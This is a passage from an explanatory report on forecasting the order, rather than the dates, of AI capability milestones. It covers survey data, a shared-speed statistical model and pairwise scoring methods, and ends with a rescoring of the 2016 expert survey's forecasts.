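# Forecasting the order in which AI capabilities arrive

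## What does it mean to forecast an order instead of a date?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Most forecasts are dates, such as the year in which machines will be able to drive trucks or do everything that human workers do. But people can also forecast an order, predicting that one ability will arrive before another without giving a year for either.

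Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One question was about a machine that could physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence instruction and whatever information a human would get for the job. Another was about a machine that could take a list of long-unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize), and solve one without further human input. The researchers' combined answers gave the wiring an even chance of being possible within 17 years, by about 2040, and the mathematics within 27 years, by about 2050.

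A forecaster can predict three things about this pair: the two dates, the order (here, wiring first), and the length of the gap (the mathematics will come ten years after the wiring, whenever that is). A gap implies an order but no dates, since 2030 and 2040 fit a ten-year gap as well as 2070 and 2080 do.

Less obviously, forecasting each date separately does not determine the order when the forecaster is unsure of the dates. Suppose someone thinks the wiring will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and the mathematics in either 2035 or 2055, with equal probability for each year. If a common cause makes both early or both late, the wiring will certainly come first. If the two are independent, there is a one in four chance that the mathematics comes first, with the mathematics arriving in 2035 and the wiring in 2050. The date forecasts are identical in both cases. If W and M are the arrival years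 of the wiring and the mathematics, a date forecast gives a probability distribution for each, an order forecast gives the probability that W < M, and a gap forecast gives a distribution for M − W. The order and gap forecasts both depend on how W and M vary together, which the separate distributions do not specify.

Grace and colleagues did not ask anyone which of the two would come first. Each respondent saw only four of 39 tasks, so if the assignment was uniformly random, fewer than one in a hundred saw both the wiring question and the mathematics question. The order "wiring before mathematics" comes from sorting the group's dates. Most of the researchers may well have believed it, but hardly any of them had the chance to say so. A direct ordering question, which asks whether A will happen before B without asking for dates, would have measured that belief.

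### Milestones and median dates

A milestone is a described capability whose arrival someone can check, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. A forecaster's probability that the milestone has arrived rises over time, and the median date is the year it reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of arrival within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

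Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data and advises against reducing such a forecast to its median year, because the spread is too large. When respondents put a probability on machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. A wide spread also matters for order. If two milestones have medians ten years apart, but each could plausibly arrive at any time over half a century, the forecaster may have only a weak view about which comes first.

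Vague wording spoils an order as well as a date, because loose definitions shift some milestones more than others. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the first published work of fiction by an AI. A program called Racter reached that milestone in 1984, with a 120-page book of odd stories and aphorisms that would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Fiction therefore came thirteen years before chess on the loose wording, but long after it if the milestone is a conventional novel with conventional merits.

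The same essay warns against proxies, which are tests used in place of the ability of real interest because they are easier to mark. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs. So a forecaster who puts "law" ahead of "driving" may be right about the exam but wrong about the profession. The essay proposes a dozen or so milestones but considers only two to meet every criterion for a good one: a top performance in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates, and a robot doing the laundry in a house that neither it nor its developers had seen before.

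Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, does badly by these standards. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to dispute a claim that it had already arrived. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." If informed people can disagree about whether an existing model is AGI, then "AGI before household robots" is already true for some of them and still open for the others, and later evidence about robots won't settle their disagreement.

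Even a carefully defined term can cause confusion when other researchers use it differently. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Grace and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecast order that includes HLMI has to specify which definition it uses.

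### Feasible, or in use?

A milestone can refer to feasibility (what machines can do) or adoption (the use of a capability in ordinary products and work). In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if a lab with top resources would need less than a year to build a system that does it. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, split the matter further, into the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the point at which society measurably changes. The stages can lie far apart. In American manufacturing, gains in productivity from electricity lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because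 they are predicting different things. (Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the old delays.)

Milestones can become feasible in one order and be adopted in another. Machines might become able to read medical scans before they can handle telephone banking, and still take over telephone banking first, because hospitals answer to regulators and must worry about liability. A forecaster who compares the feasibility of one milestone with the adoption of another has mixed up the two orders. Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's question about automating every occupation as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

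Feasibility is the better target for anyone interested in the technology itself, but nobody can observe it directly. People see only demonstrations, which require someone who wants to build them. A lab could perhaps have made a robot that assembles any LEGO set years before anyone tries. The order of demonstrations therefore reflects what labs find interesting or profitable, as well as what is hard. Waiting for machines to displace workers doesn't solve this problem because, as Second Thoughts points out, regulation and ordinary friction delay displacement in many jobs, while the occasional employer brings in AI before it is ready.

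### Orders by definition and orders as bets

Some orders follow from definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes folding laundry, so HLMI cannot arrive before laundry folding, and predicting this order is uninformative. A prediction that AI will be able to do wiring before mathematics could be wrong, because neither ability includes the other and either could come first.

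Survey answers are not always consistent with these implications. In the 2023 data, the median date for HLMI was 2047, about three years before the date for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, even though solving such problems is part of a human mathematician's job. Sorting the answers by date therefore puts HLMI ahead of a capability it includes. The two questions were mostly answered by different people, so no individual need have contradicted themselves.

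Cotra supplies a set of milestones in which both sorts of order appear. In another essay for Planned Obsolescence she defines three thresholds for the automation of any sector of the economy, according to what would happen if the humans, or the machines, suddenly vanished from it:

- Adequacy: removing all the humans cuts output by less than 100%, so the machines can just about limp along alone.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would.
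- Supremacy: removing the humans would increase productivity.

Within one sector, the definitions of adequacy, parity and supremacy fix their order. At parity, losing the AIs would cut output more than losing the humans would. No loss can cut output by more than 100%, so losing the humans must cut it by less than 100%, which means the sector has also reached adequacy. At supremacy, the sector would do better without its humans, so losing them would hurt less than losing AIs that contribute anything, and the sector has also reached parity. A fast enough advance could cross two thresholds at once, but it couldn't cross them in reverse order.

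Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, by which she means the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. She guesses that research will pass all three thresholds before production passes its first. She reasons that the systems at the end of the research sequence would learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need. The definitions don't require this order. Someone who expects robots to improve steadily while AI research keeps running into problems that need human judgment could interleave the two sequences or put production first.

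Six milestones make fifteen pairs. The definitions of the milestones fix the order of six pairs, three in each sector, and the order of the other nine has to be forecast. A forecaster who tossed a coin for each of those nine would expect to get ten or eleven of the fifteen right, which would look like skill to anyone who hadn't separated the pairs fixed by definition from the rest.

A forecaster doesn't have to rank every pair of milestones. A partial order is a consistent set of claims that some milestones come before others, and it can leave other pairs open. Cotra's definitions alone give a partial order, with two chains of three milestones and no claim about how the chains interleave. Many people's views are probably like this, confident about the sequence within mathematics or within robotics but not about how the two fit together. Sorting a list of median dates hides this, because it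 ranks every pair, including those the forecaster had no view about.

Forecasts can agree completely on order while their dates are decades apart. If one person expects the wiring in 2030 and the mathematics in 2035, and another expects them in 2060 and 2090, both expect the wiring first. Forecasts can also nearly agree on dates but disagree on order, as when one person expects the wiring in 2040 and the mathematics in 2041, and another expects the reverse. These examples treat arrival as an event that happens in a particular year. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* acknowledges that AI-driven changes tend to build up continuously and overlap, so the thresholds are a simplification, though a useful one.

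### Who makes the forecasts

The longest series of answers comes from published AI researchers, whom the research project AI Impacts has surveyed since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). For the round described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote to authors from six leading machine learning venues, offered them $50 each, and got answers from 15% of those they reached. The respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues note that they may lack general forecasting skill.

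Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes superforecasters as the people with the best track record at predicting geopolitical events, which doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median dates were 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates span nine years, but all three groups would have to agree that models will manage four-hour tasks no later than eight-hour ones.

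Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool estimates from many volunteers and use scoring rules or markets to reward accuracy. Whoever writes a question must specify in advance exactly what will count as a yes. Sarma and colleagues think this leads to narrower definitions of AGI, which probably make the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The platforms can also host questions directly about the order in which capabilities will arrive.

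Scenario authors write the future as a story, which commits them to a sequence even if they are unsure of the years. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. When they published, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

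Nearly all of these people have spent most of their effort on dates. Part of the reason is surely that someone who cares about a single endpoint, such as AGI, has nothing to put in order. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the sequence matters at least as much for planning as the timeline does. It suspects that many people have come to assume AI will change little until extremely advanced systems appear. That assumption implies a sequence, which the people who hold it seldom state or defend. It is also easier to imagine AGI arriving in a world much like the present one than in one that earlier AI systems have already remade.

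Researchers have been forecasting dates for named AI milestones since 2016, and enough of those milestones have now arrived to test whether an order is easier to forecast than a date, including whether forecasters who got the years wrong still got the order right.

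## Why might order be easier to predict than timing, and how is it scored?

Forecasters can get the dates of AI milestones wrong and still get their order right if most of their error comes from factors that affect every milestone together. For example, a slump in investment would delay both AI that can wire a home and AI that can write mathematical proofs. That would make a forecaster's dates for both wrong, but it wouldn't obviously change which came first. How much this helps depends on how much of the uncertainty is shared, and a small model can make that relationship precise.

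### A model with a shared speed

Suppose each milestone has a median waiting time, counted from today. The actual wait is this median multiplied by a factor for the overall speed of AI progress, and multiplied again by a factor for surprises that affect this milestone alone. If AI progress runs at half the expected speed, for example, everything takes twice as long. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

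log TA = log mA + S + eA

TA is the time until milestone A arrives, and mA is its median. S is the shared speed, which has the same value for every milestone and is positive when progress is slow. eA is the error specific to A. We assume S and the milestone-specific errors are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero.

Logarithms also suit the lopsided shape of many AI forecasts. One forecast in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) has a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that beats the best human engineers at coding for AI research. Its range runs from 2026 to 2040, which is two years before the median to twelve years after it. The two ends are more even when measured as multiples of the median wait from 2025, at roughly a third of that wait and five times it.

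Milestone A comes before B when log TA < log TB, which written out is

log mA + S + eA < log mB + S + eB

S appears on both sides and cancels, leaving eA − eB < log mB − log mA. The difference between two independent normal errors is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. So if σA and σB are the standard deviations of the own errors,

P(A before B) = Φ( (log mB − log mA) / √(σA² + σB²) )

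where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The uncertainty about S does not appear in the formula, so a forecaster can know almost nothing about the overall pace and still be confident about the order.

In one example, milestones A and B have median waiting times of 10 and 20 years, and each has a shared spread (standard deviation) of 0.7 and an own spread of 0.3 on the log scale. Variances add, so the total spread of each log waiting time is √(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.76. The 80% range is then about 3.8 to 26.5 years for A and 7.5 to 53 years for B. The shared error cancels in the difference between the two log waiting times, leaving only the own errors, which combine to a spread of 0.42. The log medians differ by 0.69, or 1.63 times that spread, so A comes first with a probability of about 95% even though the ranges overlap heavily.

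If the milestones share no uncertainty and each has a separate spread of 0.76, the date ranges stay the same, but the probability that A comes first falls to about 74%. A shared speed helps little, however, when the medians are close. With medians of 10 and 11 years, and the original spreads of 0.7 (shared) and 0.3 (separate), the probability that A comes first is only about 59%.

The cancellation holds even if the pace of progress varies, as long as the milestones lie at fixed points along a single path, because changes in pace then don't affect their order. But different fields may not share a path. Robotics, for example, depends on hardware and on data from the physical world, which mathematics mostly doesn't need, so one field could advance quickly while the other stalls.

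To allow for this, the forecaster can give each domain its own speed factor, with a spread of 0.6. The date ranges stay the same if the spread of the overall speed shrinks from 0.7 to 0.36. For two milestones in the same domain, the domain factor cancels just as S did, and the probability stays near 95%. For milestones in different domains, it doesn't cancel, so the combined spread rises from 0.42 to 0.95 and the probability drops to about 77%. To be 95% sure of a cross-domain order, the forecaster would need medians that differ by a factor of nearly five, instead of two.

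These spreads are illustrations, not estimates, but the model predicts that, for the same ratio between medians, forecasters will order within-domain pairs correctly more often than cross-domain pairs. The scored answers from the 2016 survey of AI researchers offer one test of this. Famous mathematical problems were also solved early, which looks like what would happen if a single domain advanced quickly.

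The model's weakness is that it assumes the medians are sound. If forecasters think wiring is easy for machines because electricians find it easy, their medians will be wrong in a way that won't cancel out. A 95% probability from this formula is only as good as the forecaster's understanding of what makes one milestone harder than another.

### When dates are easier than order

Dates are sometimes easier to predict than order. For example, two milestones might each lie on a steady trend, with medians of 10 and 10.2 years, no shared uncertainty, and individual spreads of 0.05 in log time. The 80% range for the first would run from 9.4 to 10.7 years, which would be an excellent forecast by the standards of AI. But the probability that it comes first would be only about 61%, not much better than a coin toss.

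Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply the same kind of formula to prices. They compare solar modules, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year, with a hypothetical rival whose price started at a third of solar's and on average did not change. The two trends cross after about eleven years, in 2024. At the crossing, the chance that solar is cheaper is 50%, however noisy the rival's price is. The order is easy to predict only well before or well after the crossing. They assume that the two prices move independently, so there are no shared shocks to cancel out when the prices are compared.

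They also measured how quickly trend forecasts lose accuracy, using only the data available at past dates to predict the later costs of 53 technologies. In their simplest model, the variance of the error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated new shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope. With five past changes, going from ten years ahead to twenty multiplies the variance by more than three. The real errors were larger than this model predicts because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Technologies that improved faster also improved less predictably, which is a bad sign for extrapolating AI progress.

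Misjudging the slope of a trend affects a forecast of order less than a forecast of dates. If two milestones are thresholds on the same trend, such as 50% and 80% on one benchmark, getting the slope wrong moves both dates but can't swap them. If they lie on separate trends, each slope can be misjudged by a different amount, so the predicted order can be wrong too. Date forecasts should therefore work best over short horizons with a well-measured trend, while order forecasts should work best over long horizons, for milestones that are far apart and depend on the same progress.

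### The constant-hazard race

The simplest alternative to the model is a race in which each milestone has a fixed chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. This chance is its hazard rate, λ. Whenever the first arrival happens, the probability that it is A depends only on the relative size of the rates:

P(A before B) = λA / (λA + λB)

If A has a median of 10 years, its rate is about 0.069 a year. B, with a median of 20 years, has half that rate, so A arrives first with a probability of two-thirds. Doubling both rates leaves this probability unchanged, so a shared speed cancels here too.

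The probability is two-thirds, far below 95%, because a constant hazard makes each milestone's arrival time vary widely and independently of the other's. With a median of 10 years, the 80% range runs from about 1.5 to 33 years. To reach 95%, one rate would have to be nineteen times the other. A constant hazard also implies that a milestone that hasn't arrived after thirty years of work has the same expected wait ahead as it did at the start. That might be right for a problem that depends on one lucky insight, but it poorly describes abilities that grow gradually. The formula is most useful as a cautious first guess for someone who has two medians but doesn't know what the milestones have in common.

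### Are people better at comparing than at estimating?

The shared-speed model concerns uncertainty about the world, but order could also be easier to predict because people may be better at comparing two things than at putting a number on either. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled such comparisons in 1927 with his law of comparative judgment. Each item has a position on a mental scale, a person perceives that position with some random error, and the person picks whichever item seems larger. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing correctly is Φ applied to the true difference divided by the spread of the error. The formula for milestones has the same form, but in Thurstone's model the error is in the person's perception.

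*Metrics and Mappings* (Brown and Siegler, 1993) separates two kinds of knowledge behind any numerical estimate: metric knowledge of the scale, such as how large cities generally are, and mapping knowledge of where each item stands relative to the others. Someone forecasting AI could plausibly have good mapping knowledge but poor metric knowledge, with a sound sense of which tasks are harder but little idea how many years later AI will be able to do them.

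Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two ways of asking in seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then sorted the numbers into an order and counted mistakes. In all five tasks with a known right answer, direct comparison produced fewer:

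| Task | Errors when people compared directly | Errors when researchers sorted people's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the numerical estimates of distance contained almost no usable information about order. People were also quicker at comparing than estimating in every task. This matters for AI surveys because sorting capabilities by the dates people give relies on numerical estimates, the method that did worse. Pooling many respondents removes some of the noise, but when Shah and colleagues combined answers from five people at a time, direct comparisons still ordered the distances much better.

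The order people give can also differ from the order implied by their numerical estimates. Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, asked 600 people to order images by the number of dots in them and then to guess the numbers. When participants guessed one image at a time, without seeing their earlier ordering, the typical correlation between the two orders was only 0.28 for sets of six images, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Showing participants their own ordering raised the correlation to 0.47, but the order implied by their guesses became less accurate, probably because people stuck to their earlier mistakes. Asking forecasters to make their dates fit an order they have already given could have the same drawback.

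All of this concerns facts that already exist, but *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) also included forecasts. Its undergraduate participants often ordered known facts, such as holidays or the sizes of countries, far better than chance. But when they predicted the final order of teams in American football and basketball and of contestants on the television show *Survivor*, most individuals did little better than chance. The combined rankings did well, and for football the best of them beat every individual. Sport may be an unfair test, since leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, but these results show that predicting an order can still be hard.

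Results from software development are less encouraging, and they are closer to AI forecasting because they also concern how long technical work will take. Jørgensen and Escott (2022), in *Relative estimates of software development effort*, randomly assigned 102 professional developers to estimate tasks either in hours or relative to other tasks. The relative estimates were less accurate and took longer to make. This isn't quite a test of order, because the developers had to judge how much bigger one task was than another, not just which was bigger.

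Which of two things people judge to be bigger can depend on how they are asked. In *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had 35 developers estimate two systems of similar size. Developers thought the system they hadn't begun with would take longer, by a median of 66 hours if they began with the first system and 70 if they began with the second. In another of his studies, developers put the gap between a large system and a small one at 40 or 80 hours, depending on the direction of the comparison, but the actual gap was at least 180 hours. A survey that asks directly about the order of AI capabilities should therefore ask half the respondents "Will A come before B?" and the other half "Will B come before A?"

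Stock analysts face a similar problem, because market-wide rises and falls move most shares together, much as a shared speed moves milestones in the model. Da and Schaumburg (2011), in *Relative valuation and analyst target price forecasts*, found that analysts' target prices from 1997 to 2004 were informative about which companies in an industry were better value than others, but much less so about what any of them was worth. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, in *What are Analysts Really Good At?*, traced the value of analysts' recommendations to picking stocks within an industry. They found no evidence of skill at choosing between industries or timing the market. In the model's terms, the analysts showed skill at predicting order within a domain, but not dates or order across domains.

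However, *Analysts' Industry Expertise* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2012) found that explicit recommendations about whole industries, which often come from strategy analysts, did rank industries successfully. Predicting order across domains may be a skill that different people have, or one that shows up only when somebody asks for it directly.

Comparing a forecaster's answers with one another can also cancel that forecaster's bias. LeCompte notes in *Use Analyst Target Price Forecasts to Rank Stocks?* that analysts' return forecasts run far too high. But ranking each analyst's stocks against one another, then buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth, would have earned up to 0.96% a month before costs between 1999 and 2021. An analyst who is too optimistic about every stock can still rank them well. The same should hold for an AI researcher who expects every capability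 too soon, but only when the answers being compared come from the same person.

### How to score an order

Concordance is the share of milestone pairs that a forecast puts in the right order, and a random order scores 0.5 on average. Suppose someone predicts the order A, B, C, D, E, and the milestones arrive in the order B, A, C, E, D. Five milestones make ten pairs (in general, n milestones make n(n − 1)/2). The forecast gets two of the ten wrong, A and B and also D and E, so its concordance is 0.8.

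Kendall's tau gives the same information on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect order). It is the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Without ties, tau is twice the concordance minus one.

The ten pairs are not independent, because one milestone arriving out of order can reverse several of them. If E had arrived first and everything else had gone as predicted, four pairs would have been reversed and the concordance would have fallen to 0.6. A survey with dozens of milestones yields hundreds of pairs, and anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the result.

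Concordance also ignores confidence, giving the same credit for a correct order at 51% as at 99%. The pairwise Brier score accounts for confidence. For each pair, it takes the forecaster's probability that A comes first, subtracts 1 if A did come first and 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average over all pairs, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who answers 95% scores 0.0025 when right and 0.9025 when wrong, which averages 0.0475 if such answers are right 95% of the time. But the Brier score needs a probability for each pair, which separate date forecasts don't supply.

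When a forecaster gives two milestones the same date, scorers usually count the pair as half right, as Shah and colleagues did with equal estimates. If the milestones arrive so close together that nobody can say which was first, it seems best to leave the pair out, because the score would otherwise depend on small differences in when labs published.

Milestones that haven't arrived are a bigger problem. Statisticians call these observations censored, and they are common in medical research because some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Gene expression based survival prediction for cancer patients* uses the standard rule, which counts a pair of patients if both deaths are on record, or if one patient died while the other was known to be still alive. Under the same rule, a pair of AI milestones can be scored only after at least one of them has arrived.

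Suppose that ten of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey of AI researchers had arrived. Of the 741 possible pairs, 335 could be scored. In 290 of those, only one task would have arrived, so an early score mostly measures whether forecasters picked out the first arrivals rather than how well they ordered the later ones. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* notes that censoring affects the concordance index, so scores from surveys of different ages aren't directly comparable.

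Milestones that haven't arrived yet make dates harder to score than order. *Random forests for survival data* points out that nobody can calculate the average error in years when some of the true times are unknown. Leaving those milestones out biases the score, because the ones that have already arrived are disproportionately the ones that came early. Forecasters' dates will then look too late, even if they were right on average.

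### Comparing order skill with date skill

Suppose a group gets 80% of pairs right and misses the dates by six years on average. These numbers are on different scales, so they don't show whether the group is better at order or timing. Comparing them requires a baseline for each, meaning the score that a forecaster with no special knowledge would get. For order, the lowest baseline is a coin toss. A more demanding one is a simple rule, such as ranking tasks by how long they take a person. For dates, the baseline might give every milestone the same year. Skill is then the proportion of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes, or 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's.

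Scores for order also depend on the choice of milestones, since even an unskilled forecaster will do well on a list that mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. In the shared-speed model, a forecaster who knows the medians and spreads perfectly orders about 95% of pairs correctly if the medians are 10 and 20 years, and about 59% if they are 10 and 11.

One way to compare order and timing forecasts is to turn the dates into yes-or-no questions and give every forecast a Brier score. In the worked example, with medians of 10 and 20 years, the order question has an expected score of 0.0475. Even the ideal forecaster can only give 50% to "Will A arrive within 10 years?", for an expected score of 0.25, so order looks much easier to predict. But "Will A arrive within 50 years?" gets a 98% yes and an expected score of about 0.017, which makes timing look easier. Because the result depends on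 the cutoff, a fair comparison would fix the cutoffs and the pairs before anyone knows the outcomes, and measure each set of answers against its own baseline.

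## Did the researchers surveyed in 2016 get the order right?

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 have so far ordered milestones only slightly better than chance. The evidence comes from 32 "narrow tasks", ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used the same definition of "feasible" and the same two question formats as the 2023 survey. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Each of the 352 respondents saw four tasks picked at random, so a typical task got only about 44 answers, or 22 in each format, which makes the medians noisy.

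Many of the tasks are stricter than their short labels suggest. The Go task required beating the best players after training on no more games than they had played. Lee Sedol, a champion, had probably played about 50,000 games, and AlphaGo, the program that beat him, about a hundred million. The StarCraft task required beating the best humans at least half the time from a video of the screen. The LEGO task required assembling any set with robot hardware not specialised for the job.

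### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the answers six and a half years after the survey. Outsiders can't see what a lab could build, so he asked whether any AI system had publicly done each task by February 2023. He allowed labs a year to build a system once it became feasible, so he used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The surveyed researchers' probabilities implied about nine.

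For each task, Levermore used the highest stated probability that the median forecast had reached by then. For example, the median forecast gave simple Python programming a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted it as 10%. The resulting Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But a forecaster who expected nine arrivals, had no idea which, and gave every task 28% would have scored 0.22. Levermore notes that his rounding penalises the researchers unfairly, but the score by itself is little evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

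He also altered the forecasts in two ways. First, he made every date 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as near, which changes the pace but keeps the order. The slower version scored 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) and the faster one 0.29. Second, he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, so that laundry might get the forecast for mathematical theorems. This kept the same set of dates but destroyed the order, and it scored 0.31, the worst result.

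Levermore considers the result only slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. That conclusion depends on a single random shuffle, which was an unlucky one. The right-hand column below is this report's own calculation from his published table.

| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
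| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.24 or 0.27 |
| Every date 1.5 times as near | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 (one draw) | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |

The slower version has two values because the result depends on whether a probability below 10% is counted as 10% or as zero. The 0.29 for the faster version doesn't follow from the published medians, and it isn't clear why.

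On the recalculated figures, shuffling the forecasts worsened the score about as much as getting the pace wrong by a factor of 1.5. There is still some sign that the researchers knew something about the order, since only 5% to 12% of shuffles score as well as the real forecasts (again depending on the treatment of low probabilities). But the factor of 1.5 is arbitrary. Making every date three times as near would have scored 0.39, which is worse than any possible shuffle. So the two tests can't show whether the researchers were better at order or at pace.

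They also can't show whether a predicted order stays right when the dates are wrong, because the dates forecast in 2016 were about right on average. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six tasks had arrived before their median forecast dates and six after.

### Counting the pairs

A more direct test is concordance, the share of task pairs that the researchers put in the right order, with half credit for ties. Levermore didn't calculate it, so the concordance figures are also this report's own. Each of the 10 tasks that had arrived by February 2023 came before each of the 22 that hadn't, which gives 220 pairs to score.

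| Median forecast in 2016 | Arrived by February 2023 | Not arrived by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Winning at poker; grouping images of unseen objects | Angry Birds |
| 5 to 5.5 years | Sorting long lists; answering factual questions | StarCraft; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; laundry |
| 6 to 8.5 years | None | Telephone banking; translation; high-school history essay; recognising an object seen once; Go with few games |
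| 10 years | 3D scene from a video; transcription; simple Python code; open-ended questions; questions with no settled answer; explaining game moves | Translation learned from subtitles; reading aloud; an unfamiliar computer game; all Atari games; 5 km robot race; LEGO; Top 40 song; imitation Taylor Swift song; finding the laws of a virtual world |
| 20 to 50 years | None | Newly discovered language; bestselling novel; Putnam mathematics competition; publishable theorems |

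The forecasts put 105 of the 220 pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order, and tied on 58. Counting each tie as half right gives a concordance of (105 + 29)/220, or about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. If the forecasts were assigned to the tasks at random, about 15% of assignments would score at least this high, so 0.61 is weak evidence of skill.

Poker, image grouping, list sorting and factual questions account for 81 of the 105 correct pairs and only three of the wrong ones. All four had median forecasts of five years or less. The other six tasks that have arrived all had a median of exactly ten years, and they account for 24 correct pairs, 54 wrong ones and 54 ties.

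Almost half of the tasks, 15 of 32, had a median forecast of ten years, surely in part because ten is a round number that people choose when a task sounds hard but not very hard. The medians therefore don't show whether researchers expected AI to transcribe speech, which had arrived, before it could assemble LEGO, which hadn't, even though individual researchers could have had firm views about the order.

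The other half of the respondents gave probabilities instead of years, and their answers can break many of these ties. For example, a Top 40 song and an imitation Taylor Swift song both had a median of ten years, but they gave the Top 40 song a 27.5% chance of being feasible within ten years and the imitation a 60% chance. Of the 54 pairs tied at ten years, these probabilities put 32 in the right order and 14 in the wrong order, and leave 8 tied.

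Ranking all 32 tasks by these ten-year probabilities gives 146 correct pairs, 51 wrong and 23 tied, for a concordance of 0.72. Only about one in forty random orderings would do as well. The difference between the two results suggests that the survey's usual question, which asks for years, fails to capture some of what respondents know about the order, though it would be wrong to simply pick the better result after seeing both.

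### Within and across fields

The shared-speed model predicted that forecasters would order pairs of tasks from the same field more accurately than pairs from different fields, because each field can progress quickly or slowly as a whole. One way to check this is to divide the tasks into five fields: language, speech and music; vision; games; robotics; and mathematics and code.

| Ranking used | Pairs within a field (56) | Pairs across fields (164) |
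|---|---|---|
| Median years | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chance within ten years | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The medians show no real difference, but the ten-year probabilities, which are a more sensitive measure, show a gap in the predicted direction. This is at best mild support for the model, because there are only 56 pairs within fields and none of the tasks that have arrived is a robotics task.

Levermore also saw a pattern across fields, with AI moving faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The median ranking was wrong even about the order of the game-related tasks. Researchers expected AI to manage Angry Birds, StarCraft and the quick Atari task before it could explain a game-playing machine's moves, but the explanation task came before all three.

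### How much depends on the judge?

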